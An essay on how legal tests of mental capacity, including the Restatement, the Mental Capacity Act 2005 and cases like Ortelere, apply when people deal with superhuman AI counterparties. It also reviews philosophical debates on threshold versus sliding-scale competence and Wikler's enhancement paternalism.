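# Mental capacity in law when people deal with superhuman minds

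## How the law tests mental capacity

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and courts judge it by a legal test of understanding and reasoning. An adult who has it can sign a lease, sell a house, refuse an operation or give money away, and others must accept the choice even if it is foolish. When an adult lacks it, a contract may not be binding, and for some decisions another person may have to choose instead. Judges and legislators developed the tests in disputes between humans, usually over someone with dementia, psychosis, a brain injury or a learning disability. They had no reason to consider a counterparty (the other side of a contract or negotiation) that reasons, plans and persuades far better than any human.

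Suppose a café owner, fifty years old and in good health, negotiates a ten-year lease with her landlord's AI system. The system has worked out the effect of every clause under thousands of possible futures for the street, and it can predict from her messages which terms she will fight for and which she will give up. It does not lie to her. She reads the draft, asks sensible questions, thinks about it overnight and signs. She understands the lease about as well as café owners usually do, but the system understands both the lease and her far better than she understands either.

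Under the main tests now in use, she had the capacity to sign. If those tests set a fixed standard, she would still have capacity however good the landlord's software became, but if the standard rose with the abilities of the minds she deals with, she and every other human would eventually fall short of it.

The landlord's system outmatches the tenant, but this difference in ability does not by itself mean that a court should protect her, for instance by letting her cancel the lease. It is an even weaker reason for someone else to take over her decisions.

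Under present law, an AI system is not a person and cannot be a party to a contract, so the other party to her contract is the landlord who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every US state, lets software form a contract that no human has reviewed, and that contract binds the people or firms the software acts for.

### Ability, standing and the presumption of capacity

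Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to exercise them by acts the law recognises, such as signing a contract. A baby who inherits a house holds a right to it but cannot exercise that right by selling it. Most legal systems let adults exercise their rights only to the extent that they have mental capacity, so people tend to confuse legal capacity with mental capacity.

Bielby (2006), in *The Competence of Cognitively Vulnerable Participants to Consent to Biomedical Research*, separates "decisional competence", the skills a person brings to a choice, from "legal competence", and holds that facts about skill don't determine who may decide until a moral theory connects the two. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, points out that people have the relevant abilities to different degrees, while the legal answer is yes or no.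 Somebody therefore has to decide how much ability is enough, which is a judgment about authority that no measurement can supply. If courts required perfect understanding, den Hartogh observes, they could correctly find few people competent to make any decision. Most people who sign a lease understand it only partly, as the café owner does.

In *Dexter v. Hall*, a case of the 1870s, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a "lunatic" had nothing the law could recognise as a mind, so his power of attorney was void from the start. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals abandoned that reasoning for the District in *Hernandez v. Banks* (2013). Patricia Speleos, a woman of about 84, had leased out a house for $500 a month with an option to buy it for $50,000. The trial judge found that she lacked capacity when she signed. A company that later acquired the house wanted the lease declared void so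 that it could remove the tenants. The appeals court held that such a contract is only voidable, meaning that it binds until the protected party cancels it, and neither Speleos nor anyone acting for her had done so. The court relied on the legal scholar Milton Green, who had pointed out in the 1940s that a person the law calls incompetent nearly always has some understanding, but not enough. Treating the contract as voidable also lets a court protect someone without taking over her affairs, since only she or someone acting for her can cancel it.

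Courts presume that an adult has capacity. Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes this a statutory rule in England and Wales. Maine's highest court repeated in *Bragdon v. Drew* (1995) that the law "generally presumes mental soundness", with the burden of proof on whoever wants to undo the transaction. The presumption has a practical reason, since nobody could investigate every adult before every decision. Den Hartogh gives the deeper reason that people can treat each other as moral equals only if they take each other's competence for granted.

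The presumption of capacity has an odd effect in hospitals. A patient who accepts the doctor's advice is not assessed, while a patient with the same condition who refuses it may be. Some critics consider this paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Den Hartogh thinks the alternative is worse, because doctors would have to assess everybody. In the café owner's case, the presumption means that she does not have to prove her capacity. Anyone who says she lacked it must bring evidence about her, and the cleverness of the landlord's system is not evidence about her.

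### Status, outcome and function

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, distinguished three ways of finding that someone lacks capacity: by status, by the outcome of the choice, and by function.

Under a status rule, capacity depends only on the category a person belongs to, most plainly their age. CALI's *Incapacity Defenses*, a lesson for American law students, describes 18 as a bright line and notes that mental illness has no equivalent, except that a contract is void if a court had already adjudicated the person incompetent. McKendrick's *Incapacity* explains that in English law a child can cancel certain contracts but the adult on the other side cannot. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses a proposal by Scott, a law dean, to confine the mental incapacity defence to people who were already under full guardianship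 when they signed, meaning that a court had found them incapable and someone else made decisions for them. The proposal responds to a worry that the present defence draws on misconceptions about mental illness. It would deny the defence to people who are ill, have no guardian and sign something ruinous.

An outcome rule bases a finding of incapacity on a bad choice. Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act forbids such a finding when the unwise decision is the only evidence. Outcomes can still count as evidence, however. Meiklejohn (1989), in *Contractual and Donative Capacity*, reviewed the American cases reported since 1960 and found that courts generally treat the fairness of a deal as relevant to capacity but not decisive.

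One example is a contract that N. F. Yarbrough made at 84, three days after his wife's death. He promised his nephew and the nephew's wife $12,000 from his estate if they housed him for life. He did not know how much money he had, and a savings officer thought he had been unfit to do business for two years. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the contract in 1969. The judges noted that he had long wanted the arrangement and that the couple would receive little more than a quarter of his estate.

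The outcome rule would put the café owner at greater risk of being found to lack capacity than the other two methods would, because a much better judge of leases could find a mistake in nearly any lease she signed.

A functional test assesses how a person makes a decision, regardless of what they choose. The person must be able to understand, weigh and communicate the specific decision they face. Modern capacity law mostly uses functional tests, but the rules for contracts and mental health differ in ways that matter when the other party is very intelligent.

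### The contract tests

In the United States courts often work from section 15 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners, published in 1981. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals adopted it in the Speleos case. Under subsection (1) a contract is voidable if, "by reason of mental illness or defect", a person

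- cannot "understand in a reasonable manner the nature and consequences of the transaction" (the cognitive limb), or
- cannot "act in a reasonable manner in relation to the transaction" (the volitional limb), provided that the counterparty "has reason to know of his condition".

Under subsection (2), if the terms were fair and the counterparty did not know of the illness, the right to cancel ends to the extent that performance or changed circumstances would make cancellation unjust. The court may then grant whatever relief justice requires. On the volitional limb, whether a person has any right to cancel depends on the counterparty's knowledge. On the cognitive limb, a person may cancel even if the counterparty did not know of the illness, but can later lose that right if the terms were also fair.

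The volitional limb is the newer of the two. Its best-known case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969). Grace Ortelere had taught in New York schools for some forty years when she had a breakdown in 1964, which her psychiatrist diagnosed as psychotic depression. Her husband gave up his job to look after her. On February 11, 1965, aged 60, she went to the retirement board and chose the largest pension available, which paid $450 a month but nothing after her death. Under the option she had chosen years before, she would have received $375 a month, and her husband would have received whatever remained of her $62,165 reserve when she died. She died less than two months after making the change, so her husband received nothing from the pension.

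The claim would have failed under the old cognitive test, which required a mind "wholly and absolutely incompetent to comprehend and understand the nature of the transaction". Three days before her visit, Ortelere had sent the board a letter asking eight precise questions about her options. Judge Breitel, writing for the majority, accepted that she had understood everything. He thought the old test was based on nineteenth-century psychology, and that a person could fully understand a transaction and still be unable, because of illness, to control what she did about it.

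He limited the new rule in two ways. It would help only people with a medically classified psychosis, since otherwise "few contracts would be invulnerable to some kind of psychological attack", and only if the other party knew of the illness or had been put on notice. The board had notice because she was on medical leave and the Board of Education's own doctors were examining her. The New York Court of Appeals sent the case back for a new trial. Judge Jasen dissented. He thought the letter showed that she fully understood the pension rules, and that it was sensible for a couple with no other income to want an extra $75 a month.

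Few courts have adopted the volitional limb. Meiklejohn found only two other New York cases that recognised it and qualified support elsewhere. He also doubted that the evidence in *Ortelere* supported the decision. The psychiatrist admitted that his patient had lucid intervals but said she could not have signed during one, because she would never have signed such a document if lucid. The court had hoped that psychiatry would make judges less dependent on whether a deal looked foolish, but the psychiatrist inferred her incapacity from how foolish the deal looked.

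The volitional limb covers people who understand a deal but cannot stop themselves from making it, provided the cause is mental illness or defect. It does not cover a healthy person whom a brilliant negotiator, even a superhuman one, persuades to make a deal.

Courts have also required more than a basic understanding of events. In 1989, the Massachusetts Appeals Court considered the case of Viola Farnum, a 90-year-old who had sold her house for $64,900, a little over half its value, to a 24-year-old man who mowed her lawn. Although she knew she was selling a house, the judges found that she lacked "the requisite contextual understanding", an appreciation of what the sale meant for her. This is a somewhat stricter test, but the judges tied their finding to her mental disease, her erratic conduct and her doctor's view that she could not safely live alone, and did not compare her with the buyer.

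English law puts much more weight on what the counterparty knew. In *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), a man who had signed a promissory note as surety said that he had been insane at the time. The Court of Appeal held that even if he proved this, the contract bound him unless he also proved that the lender knew he could not understand what he was doing. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for New Zealand, applied the same idea in *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), where an elderly trustee of unsound mind had sold farmland to a buyer who had no idea that anything was wrong. It upheld the sale. It held that courts must judge a contract made by a person who appears sane by the same standards as any other, and that unfairness does not undo the contract unless it amounts to a kind of fraud (unconscionability, a separate ground, concerns unfair advantage). In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), the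 UK Supreme Court stated the condition a little more broadly, as whether the other party knew or ought to have known of the incapacity.

An American with dementia who sells to an innocent buyer may be able to cancel the sale, while an English person with the same mental abilities generally cannot. The rules differ over who should bear the loss when one side is unable to make the decision and the other could not tell that.

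The High Court of Australia gave the most quoted account of mental capacity in *Gibbons v Wright* (1954), a dispute over deeds that two elderly women had signed to end a joint ownership of property. The judges said that no fixed standard of sanity applies to all transactions. Each party must be sound enough of mind to understand the general nature of what they are doing, and for a formal document this means "the capacity to understand the nature of that transaction when it is explained". A person who could not work out a mortgage alone, but who follows it once a solicitor has explained it, therefore has capacity.

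### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

The Act governs decisions about care, treatment, money and daily life for people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. It did not replace the common-law rules on contracts, but it is the fullest functional test in any statute discussed here, and an assessor who follows sections 1 to 3 goes through these steps:

1. Assume that the person has capacity. Someone who claims otherwise must show it on the balance of probabilities.
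2. Identify the decision and the information relevant to it, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding.
3. Take all practicable steps to help the person decide. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* a person who can understand an explanation suited to their circumstances, in simple language for example, counts as able to understand.
4. Ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision by any means. Failure at any one of these is an inability to decide. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough.
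5. Ask whether the inability results from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain", permanent or temporary.

The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call step 4 a "functional" test because it looks at the decision-making process. Under step 5, the diagnostic requirement, an inability to decide counts as incapacity under the Act only if an impairment or disturbance causes it. Coventry City Council tells residents that everyone has trouble making decisions from time to time, and that the Act is for people who cannot make one because illness, disability, drugs or alcohol affect how their mind or brain works.

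The UK Supreme Court settled how the last two steps relate in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). JB, a man in his thirties with autism and impaired cognition, wanted a girlfriend and a sexual relationship. The dispute was over whether he had to understand that the other person must be able to consent, and must in fact consent, before and throughout sexual activity. Lord Stephens, for a unanimous court, held that he did, because this was part of the information relevant to the decision. He also held that a court must first ask whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether there is a clear causal link between an inability to do so and an impairment. The Act's official code of practice had put the questions in the opposite order. Asking about ability first makes it harder for an assessor to assume from a diagnosis, such as autism, that the person cannot decide.

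Doctors in the United States use a similar test that has no statute behind it. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, trace the standard approach to the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. It consists of four abilities:

- understanding the relevant information;
- appreciating one's own condition and situation;
- reasoning about the options;
- expressing a choice.

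Appreciation is the only one of these abilities without an obvious counterpart in section 3. A patient may understand the risks of gangrene well enough to recite them, yet fail to appreciate them because she refuses to believe that the black foot is hers. English assessors would probably consider her case under "use or weigh". Each ability comes in degrees, so the clinician must also decide how much of each is enough. Fogal and Schwan criticise this approach because they think a yes-or-no verdict hides the ethical considerations that should determine who chooses, but they do not dispute that hospitals now work this way.

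### Relative to what?

Lawyers often say, correctly, that capacity is relative. But "relative" has at least five senses here, and only one of them would mean that the café owner lacked capacity because of whom she was dealing with.

| A standard can be relative to | What that would mean | Do present tests use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Harder decisions call for more ability | Yes, in all of them |
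| The stakes | Riskier choices call for more ability | Common in clinical practice, though contested; absent from the wording of section 15 and the Act |
| The help available | Ability counts with explanation and support included | Yes, expressly in the Act and in *Gibbons v Wright* |
| The population | The pass mark follows how other people score | Not openly; "reasonable" and "impairment" assume an ordinary human mind |
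| The counterparty | The pass mark follows the ability of the other side | No; some contract rules look at what the other side knew |

The least controversial of the five is that capacity is relative to the decision. Section 12 of the Restatement allows for partial capacity that depends on the nature of the transaction, and *Gibbons v Wright* and the Act have the same effect. Someone may be fit to buy groceries but not to mortgage a farm. Fogal and Schwan compare this with ordinary abilities, since a person may be able to kick a football but not solve a Rubik's cube. They add that how well people can use an ability also depends on how rested they are, how much time they have and what distracts them.

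This means the counterparty can affect a person's capacity only through its behaviour. A negotiator that sends the café owner three hundred pages at midnight and asks for an answer by 1 a.m. makes her worse at deciding, but even an unintelligent negotiator could do that.

Explanation, by contrast, counts in the person's favour, so a clever adviser on her side can help her meet the standard for a deal she could not have understood alone. Neither the Act nor *Gibbons v Wright* requires the adviser to be human.

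Capacity tests do not require a fixed share of people to fail however able they all are, as a norm-referenced standard would. A norm-referenced standard sets the pass mark by a person's place in a population's scores, as when a school gives its top grade to the best tenth of a class. Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis that found incapacity for medical decisions in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients, 44% of nursing-home residents and 68% of patients with learning disabilities. The shares vary because the groups differ in ability while clinicians apply roughly the same standard to each, and everyone in a sufficiently healthy group could pass.

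Still, the legal tests use ordinary people as an implicit standard. Understanding "in a reasonable manner" presumably means understanding as a reasonable human being would. An "impairment" of the mind or brain means that it works less well than human minds and brains usually do. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, and it isn't obvious that either standard would change if a different kind of mind became common.

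The landlord's knowledge, which is easy to confuse with its intelligence, can matter a great deal. If the café owner did have early dementia, an English court would ask whether the landlord knew or ought to have known it, and an American court applying the volitional limb would ask whether the landlord had reason to know. Very capable AI may well make these rules stricter for the firms that use it, because a landlord whose system can detect confusion in a few messages will struggle to argue that it could not have noticed the signs. But this knowledge only decides whether the café owner may escape the contract, and has no bearing on whether she had the capacity to make it.

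None of the tests includes the other side's intelligence. Section 15, the English rule, *Gibbons v Wright*, the Act and the four clinical abilities all concern one person and one decision. *JB* comes closest to an exception, because the relevant information in that case included a fact about somebody else. By analogy, a court might hold that the café owner must understand that she is dealing with a system far better at this than she is. She could understand that without being the system's equal, just as JB could understand the need for consent without being able to read anyone's mind.

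American courts have repeatedly declined to measure capacity by intelligence. Meiklejohn reports that the threshold for capacity remains low, that appellate courts reverse trial judges who set it too high, and that one court held in 1967 that "dullness of intellect" is not incapacity. To find incapacity, judges rely instead on evidence that a person forgets recent events, does not know the date or place, rambles, or is confused.

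The diagnostic requirement is a large part of why the counterparty's abilities don't affect a person's legal capacity. Suppose the landlord's system drafted a lease so intricate that no human could follow its consequences, however patiently someone explained them. The café owner would still have capacity under section 15 and under the Act, because no illness, defect or impairment would account for her failure to understand. The Australian formula seems more open to the counterparty's influence, because it requires a capacity to understand the transaction "when it is explained", and, taken literally, every human would lack that capacity for this lease. But the judges in *Gibbons v Wright* required only a grasp of the transaction's general nature, and she can know that she is taking premises for ten years at a rent to be set by a formula while knowing little else about the document. Even on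 the literal reading, she would lack capacity because of how the lease is written, whoever wrote it, since a careless clerk working from old precedents could have produced one just as unreadable.

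## The view that capacity is a fixed threshold

On the threshold view, everyone above a set minimum of ability has the same authority over their own life, however far above it they are. A café owner, for example, may sign a lease because she can understand leases well enough.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler showed why people might need such a view in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the period's term for people with mild learning disabilities. Laws at the time restricted these people's freedom to marry, make contracts and run their own affairs, usually on the grounds that they were much less intelligent than average and would harm themselves by choosing badly. Wikler pointed out that gifted people could use the same argument to restrict average people, who also make choices that someone cleverer would have avoided. Few average people would accept that, so they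 need a justification for restricting less able people that would not also justify restricting average people.

Wikler compared two conceptions of competence. On the first, competence depends on how a person's intelligence ranks against other people's, so nearly everyone is incompetent compared with somebody. On the second, competence means having enough ability for a task, and ability beyond that amount adds nothing to it. An average adult may then have all the ability that an ordinary contract requires, while a gifted adult has more than it needs and an adult with a learning disability may have too little.

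If capacity is a fixed threshold, it depends on whether a person can do the task, and the average person can. This is true even if the gifted are further ahead of the average than the average are of the less able. So we cannot infer that average people lack capacity from the fact that less able people do.

The comparison with the coat makes the threshold view look too strong, because extra money doesn't help anyone buy that coat, while extra ability would nearly always get the café owner a better lease. A defender of the view therefore has to accept that ability above the minimum affects how well people's lives go, and argue that it still makes no difference to who may decide. That requires an argument about equality as well as a description of the task.

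### Equal authority above a minimum

John Rawls gave philosophers the usual vocabulary for this argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that people are entitled to equal justice if they have, to a certain minimum degree, a sense of justice and the ability to form a conception of their own good. He called this a range property and compared it to lying inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. Likewise, someone who reasons brilliantly about justice has no stronger claim to it than someone who reasons passably.

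A sceptic can answer that the points also differ in their distance from the centre, and ask why anyone should care about the circle and ignore the distances. Ian Carter argued in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that part of respecting people is not looking into how well their minds work. Once someone has the minimum ability, others should treat her as opaque, which means they do not grade her reasoning and adjust her rights to the grade. Differences above the minimum are real on this account, but acting on them would be disrespectful.

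Carter's argument fits the presumption of capacity well, but it is harder to apply to a superhuman mind, which might be unable to avoid noticing how well the café owner reasons. Such a mind could treat her as opaque only by not using what it notices to decide what rights she has. Carter was mainly concerned with how political institutions should treat citizens, and his argument doesn't settle whether a landlord's system may use the same knowledge to bargain with her.

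In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan considered minds above the human range, specifically those of biomedically enhanced humans. He argued that the moral status of a person works as a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons and answer for them has that status, and being far better at this does not give someone a higher one. Those who believe in a higher status must explain what ability could ground it, other than more of the ability that people already have.

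This does not fully support the threshold view, because Buchanan also distinguished moral status from particular rights. People with severe dementia can be full members of the moral community and still lack the right to sell their houses. So even if the café owner is the moral equal of every enhanced human and every AI system, she might still lack the right to sign a lease alone.

### A liberal defence of unenhanced people

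Michael Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, addresses that question about rights. He was replying to Wikler, who had by then argued that a cognitively enhanced majority would be justified in restricting everyone else's civil liberties for their own good, just as the cognitively normal majority now restricts people it considers incompetent. Gentzel's reply is that classical liberalism allows the competent to restrict the incompetent, but does not allow the enhanced to restrict the normal. A full version of the argument needs five steps, with the middle three connecting Gentzel's starting point to his conclusion:

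1. Classical liberalism permits others to restrict an adult's liberties for that adult's own good only if the adult is cognitively incompetent.
2. An adult is incompetent if they fall below a minimum of ability, and not merely because someone else has more.
3. Cognitively normal adults now meet that minimum.
4. The arrival of enhanced people does not change the minimum, or whether normal adults meet it.
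5. Classical liberalism therefore does not permit enhanced people to restrict normal adults' liberties for those adults' own good.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) supports steps 1 and 2. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, Mill excluded children from his rule against paternalism, along with people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect properly. None of these exceptions depends on comparing one person with another. Mill would also let a passer-by hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, but only when there is no time to warn them. This exception could apply far more often if some minds could see dangers that nobody else could, and a superhuman mind would see such dangers in most human plans. But it could usually give a warning, and a person who hears the warning and still wants to go ahead is no longer acting in ignorance.

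*Epistocratic Paternalism*, an essay comparing political rule by the wise with paternalism, poses a stronger challenge to step 2. It accepts that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone, but suggests that doing so is plausibly justified when that person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. If these are two separate conditions, the threshold view still holds, because a person above the "low enough" mark is protected however wide the gap. If a very wide gap can make up for a higher level of competence, a sufficiently superior mind could be justified in taking charge of anyone. Defenders of the threshold view therefore have to insist that the conditions are separate, and Carter's argument about respect gives them a reason to.

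Step 4 is the weakest. On Wikler's second conception, people are competent if they have enough ability for a task, and enhanced people could change the tasks. If they drafted every lease, pension and insurance policy for readers like themselves, a normal adult's ability might no longer be enough, even though it had not declined. The defender might reply that people who make life harder for others may not then use the difficulty as a reason to take over. That is a reasonable principle of fairness, but it adds to the classical liberal rule about competence. The defender could instead say that the minimum is only the ability to reflect on one's own aims and act on them, and never included coping with whatever society demands. Mill's exceptions favour this reading, since childhood and delirium are conditions of the person and do not depend on how complicated the world is.

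Another reason to prefer a fixed minimum is that a relative standard could undermine people's right to refuse enhancement. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy that offers everyone safe and affordable genetic enhancement. Many people refuse because they distrust the government, scientists and large companies, and a gap opens between their descendants and everybody else's. Bognar stipulates that the state may persuade people but must respect their refusal. Under a relative standard, those who refused would fall further behind as more of their neighbours accepted enhancement, until the state could declare them incompetent to refuse. Someone who preferred to negotiate without an AI adviser could be declared incompetent to refuse one in the same way.

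### What fixes the minimum?

Defenders of the threshold view still have to explain why the minimum lies where it does. England lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, although nobody had found that 18-year-olds had become wiser. The minimum ability required of adults is less visible than an age limit, but it could be just as conventional. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) describes an argument in the literature that anyone who wants a single fixed standard must identify a natural "adequate level" of ability, and that no one has done so. It quotes den Hartogh as one of the philosophers who argue this way.

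Wikler argued that how much ability a person needs depends partly on how a society arranges its affairs, and that the majority arranges them to suit itself. Simpler contracts and more forgiving rules would bring some people with mild learning disabilities above the minimum, at some cost or inconvenience to everyone else. Where the minimum lies is therefore partly a question of how much inconvenience the majority should accept, as a matter of justice, so that others can run their own lives.

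The exact minimum can be partly a matter of convention without undermining the threshold view. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour could as well have been 28, but the reasons for having a limit are not arbitrary. The threshold view would have a problem only if there were no reason to put the minimum in one region of the scale rather than another. Bromwich and Millum (2026) offer the best candidate for such a reason in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*. They think competence consists of two different rights, each of which requires a different ability.

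A competent person has the power to change what others may do to her, for example by consenting to an operation. Bromwich and Millum think this power requires only the ability to value things, which means caring about them stably and treating them as reasons for action. A competent person also has a claim against others interfering with her decision for her own good. That claim requires a further ability, to be responsible for her decisions, because only someone who can be responsible can knowingly take on a risk.

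They illustrate the difference with Medhi, an imagined man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and is proud of helping people. He cannot remember the difference between donating blood and donating plasma long enough to compare them. He is also convinced that an early-stage drug trial will cure his leukaemia, though the trial is meant to find out how toxic the drug is. Any single standard strict enough to keep him out of the trial would also stop him from giving blood. If consent and protection from interference rest on different abilities, he can give valid consent to the blood donation while his carers keep the authority to protect him from the trial.

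Neither ability involves a comparison with anyone else. The café owner cares about her business and can answer for her decision to take the lease, even if her landlord is more intelligent than she is. But responsibility also comes in degrees, so Bromwich and Millum give the threshold view a reason for a minimum and a rough idea of where to find it, though not its exact position.

### Whether the minimum should rise with the stakes

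Many writers reject a fixed minimum for reasons unconnected with superhuman minds. They think a decision with more at stake requires more ability. The ethicist James Drane, who proposed this sliding scale in the mid-1980s, usually gets credit for it. But Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, traces similar suggestions to a US presidential commission of 1982 and to work from the 1970s. Allen Buchanan and the philosopher Dan Brock developed the best-known version. On their account, a patient choosing between two equally good antibiotics needs little ability, while a patient refusing life-saving treatment needs a great deal. An English court adopted the idea in *Re T* (1992), holding that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

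Buchanan and Brock wanted to balance two kinds of mistake. Doctors can respect the choice of someone who was unable to make it, and so let her come to harm, or they can override someone who was able to choose. The first mistake becomes worse as the possible harm grows, so Buchanan and Brock would require more ability before doctors accept a riskier choice. Supporters of this sliding standard add that a fixed one would do more damage, because it would have to be high enough for the most dangerous decisions, and many people would then fail it even when the decision was trivial.

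Under the sliding scale, a patient might have enough ability to accept an operation but not enough to refuse it, if refusing is much riskier. Philosophers have long argued about this. John Harris called it "palpable nonsense". Ian Wilks defended it with the example of an acrobat of middling skill, who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Neil Manson objected that walking a tightrope is not the same as deciding to walk it. He also argued that walking with a net and walking without one are two tasks, whereas accepting and refusing are two answers to one question.

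In *Cake or Death?*, Lawlor (2016) defends Wilks with an example that avoids both objections, taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. A gentle inquisition offers its victims a choice between cake and death. The choice is very easy, but choosing death by mistake would be a disaster. Lawlor thinks it makes sense to demand much more evident ability from someone who answers "death" than from someone who answers "cake". He claims only that the standard differs, not that anyone has more ability when saying yes than when saying no.

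Den Hartogh accepts a narrower version of the critics' point, that the standard for capacity cannot vary with the answer a person gives. Someone who has authority over a choice has it whatever she decides, so if a patient lacks the authority to refuse an operation, her acceptance does not count either, and someone else must consent for her. But the standard can vary with the options, since the task is always to choose between them, and a choice that includes a disastrous option may call for more ability. For the café owner, a ruinous lease would raise the standard for both signing and refusing. If she did not meet it, neither her signature nor her refusal would have authority.

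Bromwich and Millum raise the more damaging objection that a decision's danger and its difficulty are different things. They describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She wants surgery because she understands that it will save her life. She also agrees to an extra X-ray because it sounds like a good idea, but she does not understand whether it would be worth its cost and its slight long-term risk. On a sliding scale, assessors could find her incompetent to decide about the dangerous surgery but competent to decide about the safer X-ray, even though she understands only the first decision. Similarly, four balls are harder to juggle than three, but making the balls more dangerous would not change how many a person can juggle.

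Critics also object that the sliding scale undermines a principle held by most liberals and most doctors, that nobody may override a competent person's choice for her own good. Doing so would be hard paternalism, which interferes with truly voluntary choices, while soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not truly voluntary. If assessors can raise the standard whenever they think a choice is dangerous enough, they can always call the person incompetent and follow the principle in name only. Den Hartogh agrees that the sliding scale conceals paternalism in this way. He would rather give up the threshold altogether and openly weigh the harm, the person's own values, her abilities and the drawbacks of overruling her. Schöne-Seifert draws the opposite conclusion and defends a fixed standard. She also worries that severely disturbed patients at the bottom of the scale could count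 as autonomous simply because little is at stake.

Berens and Kim reviewed this debate systematically. They found 41 publications that argued for or against the sliding scale, dating from 1984 to 2021:

- 22 held that the ability required should itself rise with the risk.
- 12 held only that assessors should demand stronger evidence of ability when the risk is higher, while the ability required stays the same.
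- 7 accepted neither idea.

The slim majority for the sliding scale is weak evidence that the idea is right. Drane and Wilks each wrote two of the publications, Buchanan and Brock wrote two together, and Kim himself is among the supporters. The most common argument in favour, which appeared in 17 publications, was that the scale fits existing practice or ordinary ideas of competence, but that gives a critic of existing practice no reason to accept it. The review is more useful for distinguishing a higher standard from a more careful check. Wilks thought there was no real difference between them, while Lawlor thinks the difference is crucial. It certainly is for the café owner, who, like most healthy adults, would pass a very careful check of whether she meets the ordinary minimum but might well fail a higher standard.

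### Very large stakes in deals with AI

Suppose the landlord's system offers the café owner a bigger deal, in which it runs her business for the rest of her life and she signs over her house and half of everything she ever earns. If the required ability rises with the stakes, and AI systems make larger and larger deals possible, the required ability might eventually exceed that of any ordinary person. Humans would then lack capacity for the decisions that mattered most to them, even though no one had compared their minds with the machine's.

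A supporter of the sliding scale can reply that the scale has an upper limit. Buchanan and Brock described a range from a minimal to a maximal standard, and they designed it for medicine, where the worst outcome is usually death. Ordinary adults refuse life-saving treatment, and doctors accept their refusals. A contract could hardly harm the café owner more than death would, so it should not require more ability than refusing such treatment does. Some deals would also put other people's lives or savings at risk, but the threshold view is only about authority over one's own life. A government can limit what one person may do to others without finding her incapable.

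Defenders of a fixed minimum can also point out that if the stakes put a decision beyond all ordinary adults, no ordinary adult could make it on someone else's behalf either. When a court finds that a patient lacks capacity, another adult can usually decide for her, but here only an AI system or an exceptionally gifted human could. Wikler's threshold conception was supposed to prevent that result. The argument for balancing two kinds of mistake also looks weaker here, because overriding the café owner would no longer mean handing her decision to someone reliably on her side.

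Stricter checking burdens people even if nearly all of them pass. In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2017), Roberts, who supports the sliding scale, distinguishes three ways of interfering with a person's plans: checking whether she is competent, delaying her during the check, and stopping her for good. He argues that someone who has shown her competence should be free of all three, since people care about when they carry out their plans as well as whether they can. If every large deal with an AI system triggered an assessment, the café owner could lose months proving that she had capacity.

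These replies address the size of the stakes but not the difficulty of the decision. Even critics of the sliding scale accept that harder decisions call for more ability. Some, including Wicclair, say the scale is appealing because dangerous decisions are often complicated too. A superhuman mind could make a deal as complicated as it liked, even if only the rent was at stake. Under the general-nature standard of *Gibbons v Wright*, the café owner could then have capacity to sign a lease whose most important effects she could never have foreseen.

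## The view that the threshold rises with the minds around us

A minimum threshold of ability protects people only while they can do what life in their society requires. Wikler took up this weakness in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), thirty years after his first article, and his conclusion was much less comforting for average people. If cleverer people decide what society requires, the threshold can rise above the average adult's ability, even though nobody has proposed ranking minds against each other.

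Wikler's example is a move from the country to the city, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson (2009) quoted at length in his blog post *Future Incompetence*. Wikler wrote that people with mild or even moderate learning disabilities often do not seem dull to themselves as long as they stay on certain farms, but do as soon as they are in the city, though their minds are the same. A farmhand can do familiar work among people who know him, but in the city he needs a lease, a bank account and a way to tell honest strangers from swindlers. The majority has made its less able neighbours incompetent by building the city to suit itself.

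The majority then takes away some of these people's rights, to protect them from surroundings that have become dangerous for them. Wikler thought that humane governments try to leave them as much choice as is consistent with preventing serious or irreparable harm to them, or harm to others. But he saw no general belief in a natural right to run one's own life that would forbid every arrangement that puts less able people at a disadvantage. If all this is acceptable, an argument about enhancement follows:

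1. A majority may arrange society to suit its own abilities, even if some people can then no longer manage safely.
2. It may restrict those people's rights as far as their protection requires.
3. An enhanced majority could leave average people as unable to manage as some people with learning disabilities are now.
4. An enhanced majority may therefore arrange society to suit itself and restrict average people's rights for their protection.

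Wikler asked whether enhanced people would be within their rights to do this, and answered "In a word: yes." Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), who edited the volume containing his essay, described his answer in *Human Enhancement Ethics* as a tentative yes. On their account, cognitively superior people might, at least in some circumstances, have a duty to treat everyone else paternalistically. A duty is more worrying for average people than a right, because people with a right to take over can choose not to use it.

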